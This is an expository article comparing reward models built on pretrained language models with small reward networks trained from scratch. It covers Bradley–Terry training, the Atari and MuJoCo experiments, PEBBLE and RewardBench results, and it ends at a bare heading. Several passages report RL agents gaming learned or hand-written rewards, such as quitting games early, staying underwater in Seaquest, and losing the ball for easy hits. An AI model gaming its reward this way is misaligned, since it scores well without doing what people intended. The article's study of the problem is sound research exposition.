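# Reward models built on pretrained language models compared with small reward networks trained from scratch

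## What a reward model is, and the two ways of building one

A reward model is a neural network that gives higher scores to behaviour or text that people prefer. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the policy, tries things out and adjusts itself to earn more reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward as a formula or as the points in a game. A reward model instead learns from human judgements how much reward to give. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the developers of chat assistants such as Claude and Gemini have relied on it.

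Two kinds of network have served as reward models. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained small networks from random weights, using only comparisons, and used them to teach policies to play Atari video games and to move simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Since 2019, most reward models for language have started from a large language model already trained on a great deal of text. Both kinds learn from the same sort of label through the same formula, but much else changed between them, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

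### Why people compare behaviours

It is hard to write a reward function for a task like scrambling an egg, one of the examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A robot's reward has to be computed from its sensor readings, and it is unclear how to calculate from them whether an egg is well scrambled. A programmer can write a rough approximation, but a policy trained extensively on it often scores well without doing the task as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects examples, including agents that accumulate intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

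A person could demonstrate the task instead, but that works poorly for a many-jointed robot shaped nothing like a human body, and a policy trained this way has trouble outperforming the demonstrator. A person could also score everything the policy does, but reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, which is far too much for people to watch.

A reward model reduces the amount of behaviour people have to judge. They judge a small sample, a network is trained to predict their judgements of the rest, and the policy is trained on the network's predictions. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. That was enough to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula.

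Labellers are asked for comparisons rather than scores mostly because people are bad at scoring consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, at first tried ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and ratings drifted during training as labellers got used to the policy's changing output. If most scores were 7 or 8, a careless worker could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Christiano and colleagues likewise found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores. They also ran a test with a simulated labeller that knew the true reward, to remove human inconsistency. On the robot tasks, fitting comparisons still worked much better than fitting the true reward totals, probably because the totals varied so much in scale. On Atari, where they had clipped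 the rewards to a narrow range, neither method was consistently better.

Comparisons lose information about how much better one clip is than another. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out that comparing a clip worth 10 points with one worth 11 gives the same label as comparing it with one worth 100. The network can learn the difference only if other comparisons link the two.

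### The loop

The procedure of Christiano and colleagues has three parts, which run at the same time and feed one another:

1. The policy acts in its environment. The reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from what the policy has been doing. A person says which clip is better, calls it a tie, or declines to judge.
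3. The reward model trains on the comparisons so far, and its updated scores go back to part 1.

The first clips come from a policy that moves at random, so labels on them carry little information about skilled play. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the reward model has no labels for. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Part 2 therefore keeps running. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their labels at the start, results were poor.

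Some reward models are not updated with new labels while the policy trains. Ziegler and colleagues found that for simple style tasks, such as continuing a story cheerfully, labels on the starting model's output worked as well as labels collected during training, while summarisation seemed to benefit from the newer labels. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent paper on robot navigation, trains the reward model offline, freezes it, and adds its scaled output to a reward the environment already provides.

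### From comparisons to scores

A label says only that one option beat another. To get scores out of such labels, nearly everyone in both lines of work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden score $r$, and that the log-odds of preferring option $a$ to option $b$ equal the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

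Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. In the control experiments, $r(a)$ is the sum of the scores for every step in a clip, while in language tasks it is usually one score for a whole response.

Training then means choosing the network's weights so that the labels people actually gave come out as probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

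$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If a reward model scores one response 1.5 and another 0.5, the difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, if the person chooses the first response, and $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, if they choose the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap equals, in size, the probability the model gave to the response the person did not choose. Training therefore widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27 when the person chooses the first response, and narrows it with a gradient of size 0.73 when they choose the second. A tie counts as half a vote for each response, and its loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

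Adding 10 to both scores makes them 11.5 and 10.5. The difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. In the formula, the extra factor $e^{10}$ appears in every term and cancels. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and zero does not mark the border between good and bad. In language tasks, labellers normally compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss either. As a result, these labels don't make a score of 2 for a poem comparable with a 2 for an answer to a tax question.

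Multiplying the scores does change the predicted probability. Doubling the original scores to 3 and 1, for example, raises it to 0.88. The loss therefore depends on scale, but the ranking of behaviours by total reward does not, and that ranking is enough to determine which behaviour is best. However, Ibarz and colleagues found the policy's training algorithm very sensitive to the size of the rewards, and rescaled the reward model's output to a standard deviation of 0.05. Ziegler and colleagues set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1. After such rescaling, a gap between two scores no longer translates directly into a probability.

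*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends judging the model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether preferences predicted with 80% probability hold 80% of the time) and its downstream effects, rather than treating its raw score as a measure of value.

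The Bradley–Terry model is also a simplification. If people prefer $a$ to $b$ 73% of the time and $b$ to $c$ 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer $a$ to $c$ 88% of the time, but real preferences need not follow this rule. When two members of Ziegler's team each picked the best of four texts, they agreed only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random picks. The model treats that disagreement as noise around one shared scale, even if no such scale exists.

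### Pretraining, and training from scratch

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A reward model trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from the comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues write that for Atari, the model has to learn vision from scratch. It must learn to pick out a ball on the screen and learn that hitting the ball is good, all from the same few thousand labels.

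Pretraining is earlier training on a large body of data without preference labels. For language models, the usual task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model that gets good at this learns grammar, facts and something about what people like, all before it is trained on any comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which Frank is mad that his vacuum robot broke the vase. To predict "mad", a model has to have learned that people don't want their vases broken.

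Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model this way in 2019. They took a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (weights), put a new, randomly initialised output layer on top to produce the score, and trained it on the human choices. The method has barely changed since. Lambert's current textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard reward model as a language model with a small linear layer added, usually trained for a single pass through the comparisons. The starting model can now be much larger. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model with 72 billion parameters.

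Researchers still use small networks, however. According to *PrefMoE* (2026), the most common reward model in preference-based control research is a plain feed-forward network that scores each state-action pair on its own.

The word "pretrain" can be misleading in the older papers. Christiano and colleagues apply it to 200 passes over the early Atari comparisons before the policy starts to learn. The network is trained only on comparisons in that phase, so it still counts as trained from scratch.

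### What else changed

The Atari work and the language work differ in at least six ways, including their starting weights, so comparing them does not isolate the value of pretraining.

| | Atari and MuJoCo, 2017–2018 | Language, 2019 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's starting weights | Random | A pretrained language model, plus a new output layer |
| Network size | A few small layers | 774 million parameters in 2019, 72 billion in a 2025 example |
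| Input | Simulator state, or four stacked 84×84 game images | The text of a prompt and a response |
| What gets a score | Each time step, summed over a clip | The whole response, once |
| Policy at the start | Random weights in 2017; often trained on human play first in 2018 | A pretrained language model |
| KL penalty | None | Usual |

The KL penalty reduces the policy's reward as its output probabilities move away from those of its starting model. Ziegler and colleagues added it partly to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are valid. The robot experiments of 2017 used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version. Over many updates, the policy can still move any distance from where it started.

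The difference in any of these rows can produce an effect that looks like it came from pretraining. If a policy finds fewer loopholes in a language reward model than in an Atari one, pretraining might have made the scores more robust, or the KL penalty might have kept the policy away from the loopholes. The scoring method also affects how often the policy gets guidance. Kaufmann and colleagues note that when a clip's score is a sum over steps, training can spread reward over the moments that tend to occur in preferred clips, which gives the policy more frequent guidance than one score for a whole response. Smaller differences include the number of options per comparison (two for the games, four for Ziegler's labellers) and the number of passes over the labels.

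A fair test would use the same network design, comparisons and policy training method throughout, and change only whether the reward model starts from pretrained or random weights. Few studies do this, because nobody would choose to train a network with billions of random weights on a few thousand labels. Researchers who train from scratch therefore also use small networks, so the first two rows of the table change together.

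Ibarz and colleagues came fairly close to making this comparison in 2018. They kept the Atari task but built the reward model with some layers from an image network pretrained on CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs. They also tried a randomly initialised convolutional network. They report needing slightly fewer labels on a few games, but they describe the results of both variants together, so the gain may not come from pretraining at all.

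In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same preference data and compared them within size groups. The best starting model beat the usual choice, Meta's Llama 3, by 3% to 14%. They also compared several versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the starting weights. The reward model built from the version with only next-word pretraining scored 72.9 on RewardBench, a test made of pairs of responses where guessing would score 50. The one built from a version also trained on example responses scored 84.2. The design, size and preference data were the same, so the difference in earlier training accounts for the 11-point difference in score. But both versions had been pretrained, and the 40 models did not include a Llama with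 random weights.

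## The small reward networks used for Atari and MuJoCo

Christiano and colleagues designed two reward networks in 2017. The one for simulated robots had about 5,000 parameters when the robot was simple, and the one for Atari games had about 65,000. The reward model that Ziegler and colleagues made from GPT-2 in 2019 was about 12,000 times larger than the Atari network.

### The two networks

The robot network takes in the policy's action and numbers directly from the simulator, such as joint angles and speeds. These inputs pass through two layers of 64 units each, then to a single output, which is the reward for that time step. Each unit in the two layers computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. If the result is negative, the unit multiplies it by 0.01 before passing it on.

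Hopper, a one-legged robot, has 11 state numbers and 3 motors. If the network receives all 14, its parameter count is

$$(14 \times 64 + 64) + (64 \times 64 + 64) + (64 + 1) = 5{,}185$$

The Atari network's input is four consecutive grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Together, the images show which way a ball is moving as well as where it is. They pass through four convolutional layers with 16 filters each. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and performs the same calculation at every position, so a filter that responds to a ball in one corner will respond to it anywhere. The filters measure 7×7 in the first layer, 5×5 in the second, and 3×3 in the last two. The convolutional layers are followed by a layer of 64 units and a single output.

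If the convolutions add no padding at the edges, the picture shrinks from 84 pixels across to 26, 11, 9 and finally 7. Leaving out batch normalisation (explained below), the parameters are:

| Part of the Atari network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Four convolutional layers | 14,208 |
| Layer of 64 units, fed by 7 × 7 × 16 = 784 values | 50,240 |
| Output | 65 |
| Total | 64,513 |

Ibarz and colleagues reused this design in 2018. They left the policy's action out of the input, because adding it did not improve performance.

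Both teams also removed some cues that could reveal the reward. They covered the score display with a black rectangle so that a network could not learn to get the reward from the digits, and they hid the end of each game from the policy. In the standard robot tasks, an episode stops when the robot falls over, which by itself reveals that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty that the policy had to learn about from the comparisons.

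### Guards against overfitting

A network with 64,500 parameters trained on a few thousand labels can overfit, memorising the labels without learning anything that carries over to new clips. Both papers combined several methods to limit this.

The main safeguard against overfitting in 2017 was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Large weights let a network respond sharply to small details of its input, so the penalty favours smoother functions. If the penalty is too weak, the network memorises its training labels, and if it is too strong, the network can't fit the real pattern. Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of the labels, about 37%, and adjusted the penalty's strength during training to keep the loss on those labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Ibarz and colleagues used the same range and changed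 the strength by 0.1% per training step whenever the ratio left it.

The held-out fraction of 1/e probably comes from how Christiano and colleagues sampled their training data. They trained an ensemble of networks, each on $n$ labels drawn with replacement from the $n$ available. A given label is left out of a network's sample with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, which approaches 1/e as $n$ grows. With 700 labels, each network has about 440 for training and 260 for validation. The ensemble wastes little data, because a label missing from one network's sample is usually in another's. Ibarz and colleagues kept the fraction but trained only one network, so they used over a third of their labels only to set the regularization strength.

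On Atari, the convolutional layers also used dropout and batch normalisation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step, so no part can depend on another particular part being active. Batch normalisation rescales each filter's output using its mean and variance over the current batch of examples. It mainly makes training more stable, but it also makes a clip's score vary slightly with the other clips in its batch, which makes exact memorisation harder.

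Ibarz and colleagues added two more safeguards. They put random noise on the input images, with an amplitude of 0.1 where black is 0 and white is 1, to stop the network recognising training clips by their exact pixel values. They also added a penalty proportional to the square of the predicted rewards. Without it, a network that already ranks every training pair correctly can still lower the Bradley–Terry loss by spreading the scores further apart. A gap of 2 in the right direction gives a loss of 0.13 and a gap of 4 gives 0.02, but no gap brings it to zero. With the penalty, very large scores add more to the total loss than they remove. The penalty also pulls the average score towards zero, which the comparisons alone leave undetermined. Both teams also assumed that 10% of answers were random.

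### What the labels achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested eight MuJoCo tasks. With 700 human labels, the policies came close to those trained on the true reward on all eight, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, which always favour the clip with the higher true reward, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This is because the learned reward tends to be positive for any behaviour that usually leads to something good, so the policy gets useful signals earlier.

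The human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The evidence for the human labels is thin, because each human result is a single run, while the simulated results average five, and one of the authors did the labelling for two of the tasks.

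For behaviours with no existing reward formula, the researchers gave all the labels themselves. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Training another robot, Half-Cheetah, to move forward on one leg took 800 comparisons. Training a policy to drive level with other cars in the Atari game Enduro took about 1,300, though changes in the background disrupted its driving.

People took three to five seconds to answer an average query. The clips lasted one to two seconds, a compromise because longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. On the robot tasks, using single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons to get the same results.

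Atari was harder. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human labels per game on seven games, and the results were mixed:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated labels were enough to match or approach training on the true reward, and human labels generally did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse.
- On Seaquest and Q\*bert, simulated labels eventually got close, but more slowly. With human labels, the Q\*bert policy never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.
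- On Breakout and Space Invaders, simulated labels never caught up.
- On Enduro, human labels beat training on the true reward. A policy exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely sees a reward, but the labellers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

Not all of these differences are due to the reward network. Ibarz and colleagues kept its architecture but trained the policy with DQN, which estimates the value of each possible action. Christiano and colleagues had used A2C, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The table gives approximate scores reported by Ibarz and colleagues for simulated labels. In the last two columns, the policy also learned from recordings of an expert player, and in the third column, software generated some extra comparisons from those recordings.

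| Game | A2C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN with expert play, 6,800 labels | DQN with expert play, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Q\*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Enduro's score rises from 0 to 1,600 between the first two columns, while BeamRider's falls by more than two-thirds. The two studies also differ in regularisation and label count, but the policy algorithm is the most obvious possible cause, so a poor game score doesn't show that the reward model was poor.

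The last two columns come closer to isolating the effect of the reward, and here the learned reward usually does worse. The comparison is still uneven, because the true reward is available at every step and the labels are not. The learned reward does worst on Seaquest because the teams had hidden the end of the game from the policy. The player's submarine must surface for air, but running out brought only a small penalty, which the policy could more than make up for by staying down and shooting.

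### How well the Atari model fitted its labels

Game scores depend on the quality of both the reward model and the policy, so Ibarz and colleagues also examined the reward model directly. They first checked how closely it reproduced its training labels.

Even a perfect model can't reach zero loss if some labels are ties. The lowest possible loss on a tie is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If 60% of the labels are ties, the average loss can't fall below $0.6 \times 0.693$, about 0.42. Games in which points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, produce many pairs of clips where nothing happens, so their minimum loss is high.

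In BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss came fairly close to the limit. In Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest it was 50% to 100% above the limit, and in Enduro it was more than four times the limit, though the Enduro policy still played well. Enduro awards points continuously according to the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips often differ by a single point, and the simulated labeller still picks a winner. The network failed to learn many of these tiny distinctions but did learn that crashes are bad. This check used training labels, so it shows that the network was flexible enough for most of the games, but not how well it would do on unfamiliar clips.

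The second check compared the model's rewards with the game's own points, both summed over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. The scale and zero point of the learned reward are arbitrary, so perfect agreement would put all the stretches on a straight line when the two sums are plotted against each other. With simulated labels, agreement was reasonably good in most games, and better over the long stretches. This check used the most successful of the simulated-label runs, so a typical run may show weaker agreement.

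With human labels, the learned reward agreed poorly with the game's score in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In the first two, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the model sometimes rewarded losing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the policy became passive. Labellers also made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons, but these did significant damage only in Montezuma's Revenge. The same architecture agreed well with the score in these games when the labels came from the score, so its small size was probably not the main problem.

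### Why MuJoCo asked little of the reward model

The MuJoCo results look stronger than the Atari ones and came from far fewer labels, but the reward model's task was much easier because the simulator had already computed everything relevant. For example, the instructions for the Half-Cheetah robot were to prefer the clip in which it moved right faster, and its forward speed is one of the simulator's state variables.

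The true rewards were also very simple functions of these inputs. Christiano and colleagues note that all were quadratic, so their most complicated terms were an input squared or two inputs multiplied together. They add that a simpler method would have been enough for these tasks, but they chose a neural network so that the same system could learn behaviors like backflips.

For Hopper, a quadratic function of 14 inputs has 119 coefficients to fit, 14 for the inputs themselves and 105 for their squares and products. The constant term doesn't count because it cancels when two clips of equal length are compared. Since a clip's score is a sum over its steps, one can add up each of the 119 quantities over the clip and fit the coefficients by ordinary logistic regression, with no hidden layers. Seven hundred labels would give about six per coefficient. The number of possible products grows quickly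 for robots with more joints, but their true rewards still used only a few of them.

The MuJoCo experiments show that a few hundred comparisons are enough to learn a simple function of good features. They don't show that comparisons can teach a network to find those features, which only the Atari network had to do. In this respect, the MuJoCo experiments resemble the later language work more than the Atari experiments do, because a reward head on a pretrained language model also receives features that are already computed.

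### What later control research uses

The next widely used system, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), kept the small reward network but improved most of the method around it. It used an ensemble of three reward networks, each with three layers of 256 units and outputs limited to between −1 and 1. The "unsupervised pre-training" in the paper's subtitle refers to the policy; the reward networks still start from random weights. Before people provide any labels, the policy explores for 10,000 steps, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. This gives people varied behaviour to compare instead of random movements.

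PEBBLE also gets more out of each label by reusing old experience. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for all the policy's past experience and trains the policy on it again. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 simulated labels performed as well as its counterpart trained on the true reward. A modernised version of the 2017 method did worse than its own true-reward counterpart, even with up to 2,100 labels. Robot-arm tasks took more labels, with budgets from 2,500 to 50,000.

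Lee and colleagues also taught a hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, against 900 in 2017. In both cases the researchers labelled the comparisons themselves and judged the results by eye, and the simulators differed, so the eighteenfold reduction is only a rough figure. Still, a large reduction was possible without pretraining the reward model. A drop in label counts can therefore be credited to pretraining only after ruling out improvements of this kind.

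The same group, joined by Anca Dragan, then turned this setup into a benchmark, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021). It used the same reward networks but replaced the perfect simulated labeller with several flawed ones. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one answers more randomly the more closely matched the clips are, and one gives most weight to the end of a clip. Others declare ties or skip pairs in which both clips are poor. Both PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method often did poorly when some labels were wrong. Ties and skipped pairs did not hurt performance in this way, and on a hard four-legged walking task they were more useful than forcing a choice on every pair.

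B-Pref includes only tasks in which the network receives the robot's state and the true reward arrives frequently. It explains that images would add the separate problem of learning good features. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it means that a standard test for reward learning in control leaves out feature learning, where pretraining would be most likely to help.

Researchers still use these methods. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares a new method with PEBBLE and two other preference-learning algorithms on six simulated-robot tasks. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PEBBLE to study labelling errors. On one robot-arm task, PEBBLE's average return fell from about 850 with 10% of labels wrong at random to 37 with 40% wrong, although returns varied enormously across the 10% runs.

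The networks have grown, but not by much. The next table gives each network's parameter count, assuming Hopper's 14 inputs and treating every listed layer as a hidden layer. The two 2026 entries come from *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues) and *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues).

| Reward network | Hidden layers | Parameters with 14 inputs |
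|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, MuJoCo | 2 of 64 units | 5,200 |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE and B-Pref | 3 of 256 units | 136,000 in each of three copies |
| Luu and colleagues, locomotion | 2 of 256 units | 70,000 |
| Taranovic and colleagues, simpler version | 3 of 512 units | 534,000 |

Some researchers now use transformers, the architecture behind language models, to score a whole sequence of steps together. *PrefMoE* describes one of these, PrefMMT, as the state of the art among sequence-based preference models. Transformers can also be trained from scratch, as Taranovic and colleagues did with theirs. They compared it with a plain feed-forward network on ten robot-arm tasks, using simulated labels. With 50 labels, the policies succeeded 51.6% of the time with the transformer and 50.8% with the plain network. With 500 labels, the success rates were 78.2% and 78.3%. Both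 networks predict advantages (how much better an action is than what the policy would normally do) rather than rewards, but they learn from comparisons through the same formula as reward networks.

How the policy used the scores mattered much more. A comparison constrains only the clips' total scores, so many ways of dividing each total among the steps fit the label equally well. Most methods, including the 2017 one, still train the policy on the score of each step. When Taranovic and colleagues used clip totals instead, success with 500 labels rose from 67% to 78% for the plain network and from 63% to 78% for the transformer. Their data suited this approach because each clip came from a single policy and so was fairly consistent in quality. Clip totals would work less well if clips mixed good and bad actions.

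Luu and colleagues use a pretrained video model to help label data for a small reward network, which they train from scratch. They start with 10 labelled pairs of clips and extend those labels to thousands of unlabelled pairs by using the video model to match clips that look alike. The reward network then learns from all of these pairs.

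## How a pretrained language model is turned into a reward model

The conversion of GPT-2 by Ziegler and colleagues shows, step by step, how a language model becomes a reward model.

### Replacing the output layer

GPT-2 splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. The 774-million-parameter version has 36 layers, which turn each token into an embedding, a list of 1,280 numbers that depends on that token and everything before it. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the embedding by a matrix with a row of 1,280 weights for every token in the vocabulary, or about 64 million weights.

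Ziegler and colleagues used a single row of 1,280 random weights in place of this matrix. This row is the reward head, and it produces one number:

$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $h$ is the embedding of the last token, $w$ is the head's weights, and $b$ is a constant that cancels when rewards are compared. The last token is the natural choice because only its embedding can depend on the whole response. Only the head starts from random values, and it has about a quarter as many weights as the 5,185-parameter network for Hopper.

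Training adjusts the whole network, but only slightly. Ziegler's team set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to $1.77 \times 10^{-5}$. They made one pass through the labels, in batches of 8 for style tasks and 32 for summarisation, so 5,000 style labels gave 625 updates. Unlike the Atari researchers, they turned dropout off and relied on the single pass to limit overfitting.

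Their labellers picked the best of four responses, so the loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_{\text{best}})}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

The last step was the rescaling described earlier, which the team based on the scores of responses from the starting language model.

When new labels arrived during policy training, the team went back to the pretrained model and attached a new, randomly initialized head instead of continuing to train the existing reward model. They then made one pass through all the labels collected so far, so no reward model was trained on the same label twice. They did this 19 times in a run.

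The random head can disrupt early training because the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding is $w$, so the first updates push the base model's embeddings in a random direction. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports that training the entire model at once with an untrained output layer made the model worse at first, and adds a preliminary training stage for this reason. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) drew the head's weights from a distribution with variance $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the embedding size, so that the initial scores would not grow with $d$. The result still depended on the head's random values and the order of the data, so they trained 3 to 10 copies and kept the one that did best on held-out labels.

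*CRISP* (2026) follows nearly the same recipe. It puts a randomly initialized linear head on the last token of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, then trains all the weights at learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1 \times 10^{-5}$. The main difference is that it makes two passes through the data. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass can help. Eight of their 18 best reward models, one for each combination of base model and training data, had trained for two passes.

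### One score for the whole response

The Atari and MuJoCo networks score every time step and add up the results, while a language reward model normally gives one score at the end of the response. That single score can depend on how distant parts of the response fit together. If the fifth paragraph of an answer contradicts a correct first paragraph, the last token's embedding can reflect both paragraphs. A sum of per-step scores can't capture the contradiction if each score depends only on its own step.

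Summing per-token scores would also be awkward for text because responses differ in length. Adding 0.1 to every token's score would raise a 200-token response by 20 points and a 50-token response by 5, which would change the predicted preference. The control experiments avoided this problem by comparing clips of equal length. When each response gets a single score, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preference unchanged, even if the responses differ in length.

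Scoring only the finished text gives the policy sparser guidance than scoring each part would. In Stiennon's experiments, the policy wrote a summary of up to 48 tokens before the reward model scored anything, and the training algorithm had to work out which tokens had contributed to the score. For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, developers sometimes apply the head after each step of a solution instead.

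### Which model to start from

A developer can start from a model with only next-word pretraining, from one that has also learned to follow instructions, or from the policy itself. Stiennon and colleagues first trained their language model on human-written summaries, then used it as the starting point for both the reward model and the policy. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly replaces the word-prediction layer of its supervised policy with a reward head.

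Two 2025 studies, the one by Ahrabian and colleagues described earlier and another by Malik and colleagues, tested different versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In most categories of Malik and colleagues' test, the reward model must pick the best of four responses, so guessing would score about 25 rather than 50. Tulu 3 is an openly documented chat model whose developers released the version from each training stage.

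| Starting version of Llama 3.1 8B | Ahrabian and colleagues, RewardBench | Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word pretraining only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example responses | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3, after further training on preferences | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Meta's own chat version | 83.2 | 72.8 |

The version with only next-word pretraining came last in both studies. On RewardBench, it scored close to the version trained on example responses in ordinary conversation (93.9 against 95.3), but much lower on difficult chat pairs (53.7 against 70.8) and safety (64.7 against 84.9). Ahrabian and colleagues think the chat models did better because they had seen many related examples in their earlier training.

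The studies disagree about the later stages, which are the closest test here of starting from an already optimised policy. Scores fell by 4 points in one study and rose by half a point in the other. The amount of preference data may explain the difference. Ahrabian and colleagues used one small dataset, while Malik and colleagues combined two datasets totalling about 350,000 comparisons, which gives the reward model more chance to make up for a worse start. But the benchmarks also differ, so this is only a guess.

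Particular skills also carry over from the language model to the reward model. A reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model scored 71.6 on mathematics in RewardBench 2, while one built on a Llama model ten times larger scored 69.9.

The starting model that gives a reward model the highest benchmark score is not always the best choice for training a policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the Tulu version fine-tuned on example responses, which initially averaged 54.1 on a set of language tasks. Reward models that were well matched to the policy raised that average to about 60, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models built on Meta's chat version scored higher on the benchmark but often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend building the reward model on a model related to the policy.

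A reward model can start from a model related to the policy rather than from the policy's current weights. Ziegler and colleagues started theirs from the original language model even late in training, after failing to make one shared network work as both policy and reward model.

### How much of the network to train

The cheapest option is to freeze the base model and train only the head. The predicted preference is then

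$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h_a - h_b)\big)$$

This is logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. Training is fast because the embeddings can be computed once with the base model and stored. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) reports that training a small reward model on stored embeddings usually takes one to five minutes without a GPU.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) freezes the language model and updates only the head while the policy trains, because retraining the whole reward model at the same time would take too much compute. It also cites earlier findings that retraining just the last layer on a small dataset can make a network more robust. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) extends the approach to images and obtains strong results from a linear head on a frozen vision-language model, using altered captions as training data.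 However, the choice of training pairs affects what the head learns to detect, and a higher benchmark score does not always mean that the head selects better captions from a policy's samples.

A head can only reweight features that the base model already computes. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow limited changes to those features by adding the product of two thin trainable matrices to each large weight matrix, which stays frozen. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, adapters of rank 128 add $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 128$, or about 1 million trainable weights. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* found no significant difference in quality between training rank-128 adapters plus the head and training everything, and used the adapters to save memory.

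*Tiny Reward Models* (2025) uses pretrained text models with 150 and 400 million parameters. A variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately did significantly better on reasoning than training the full weight matrices. That result comes from a search over many settings, so other settings may explain part of the improvement. Still, if adapters do about as well as full training, training on comparisons probably changes which existing features the model uses, rather than creating many new ones.

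### Rewards read from probabilities

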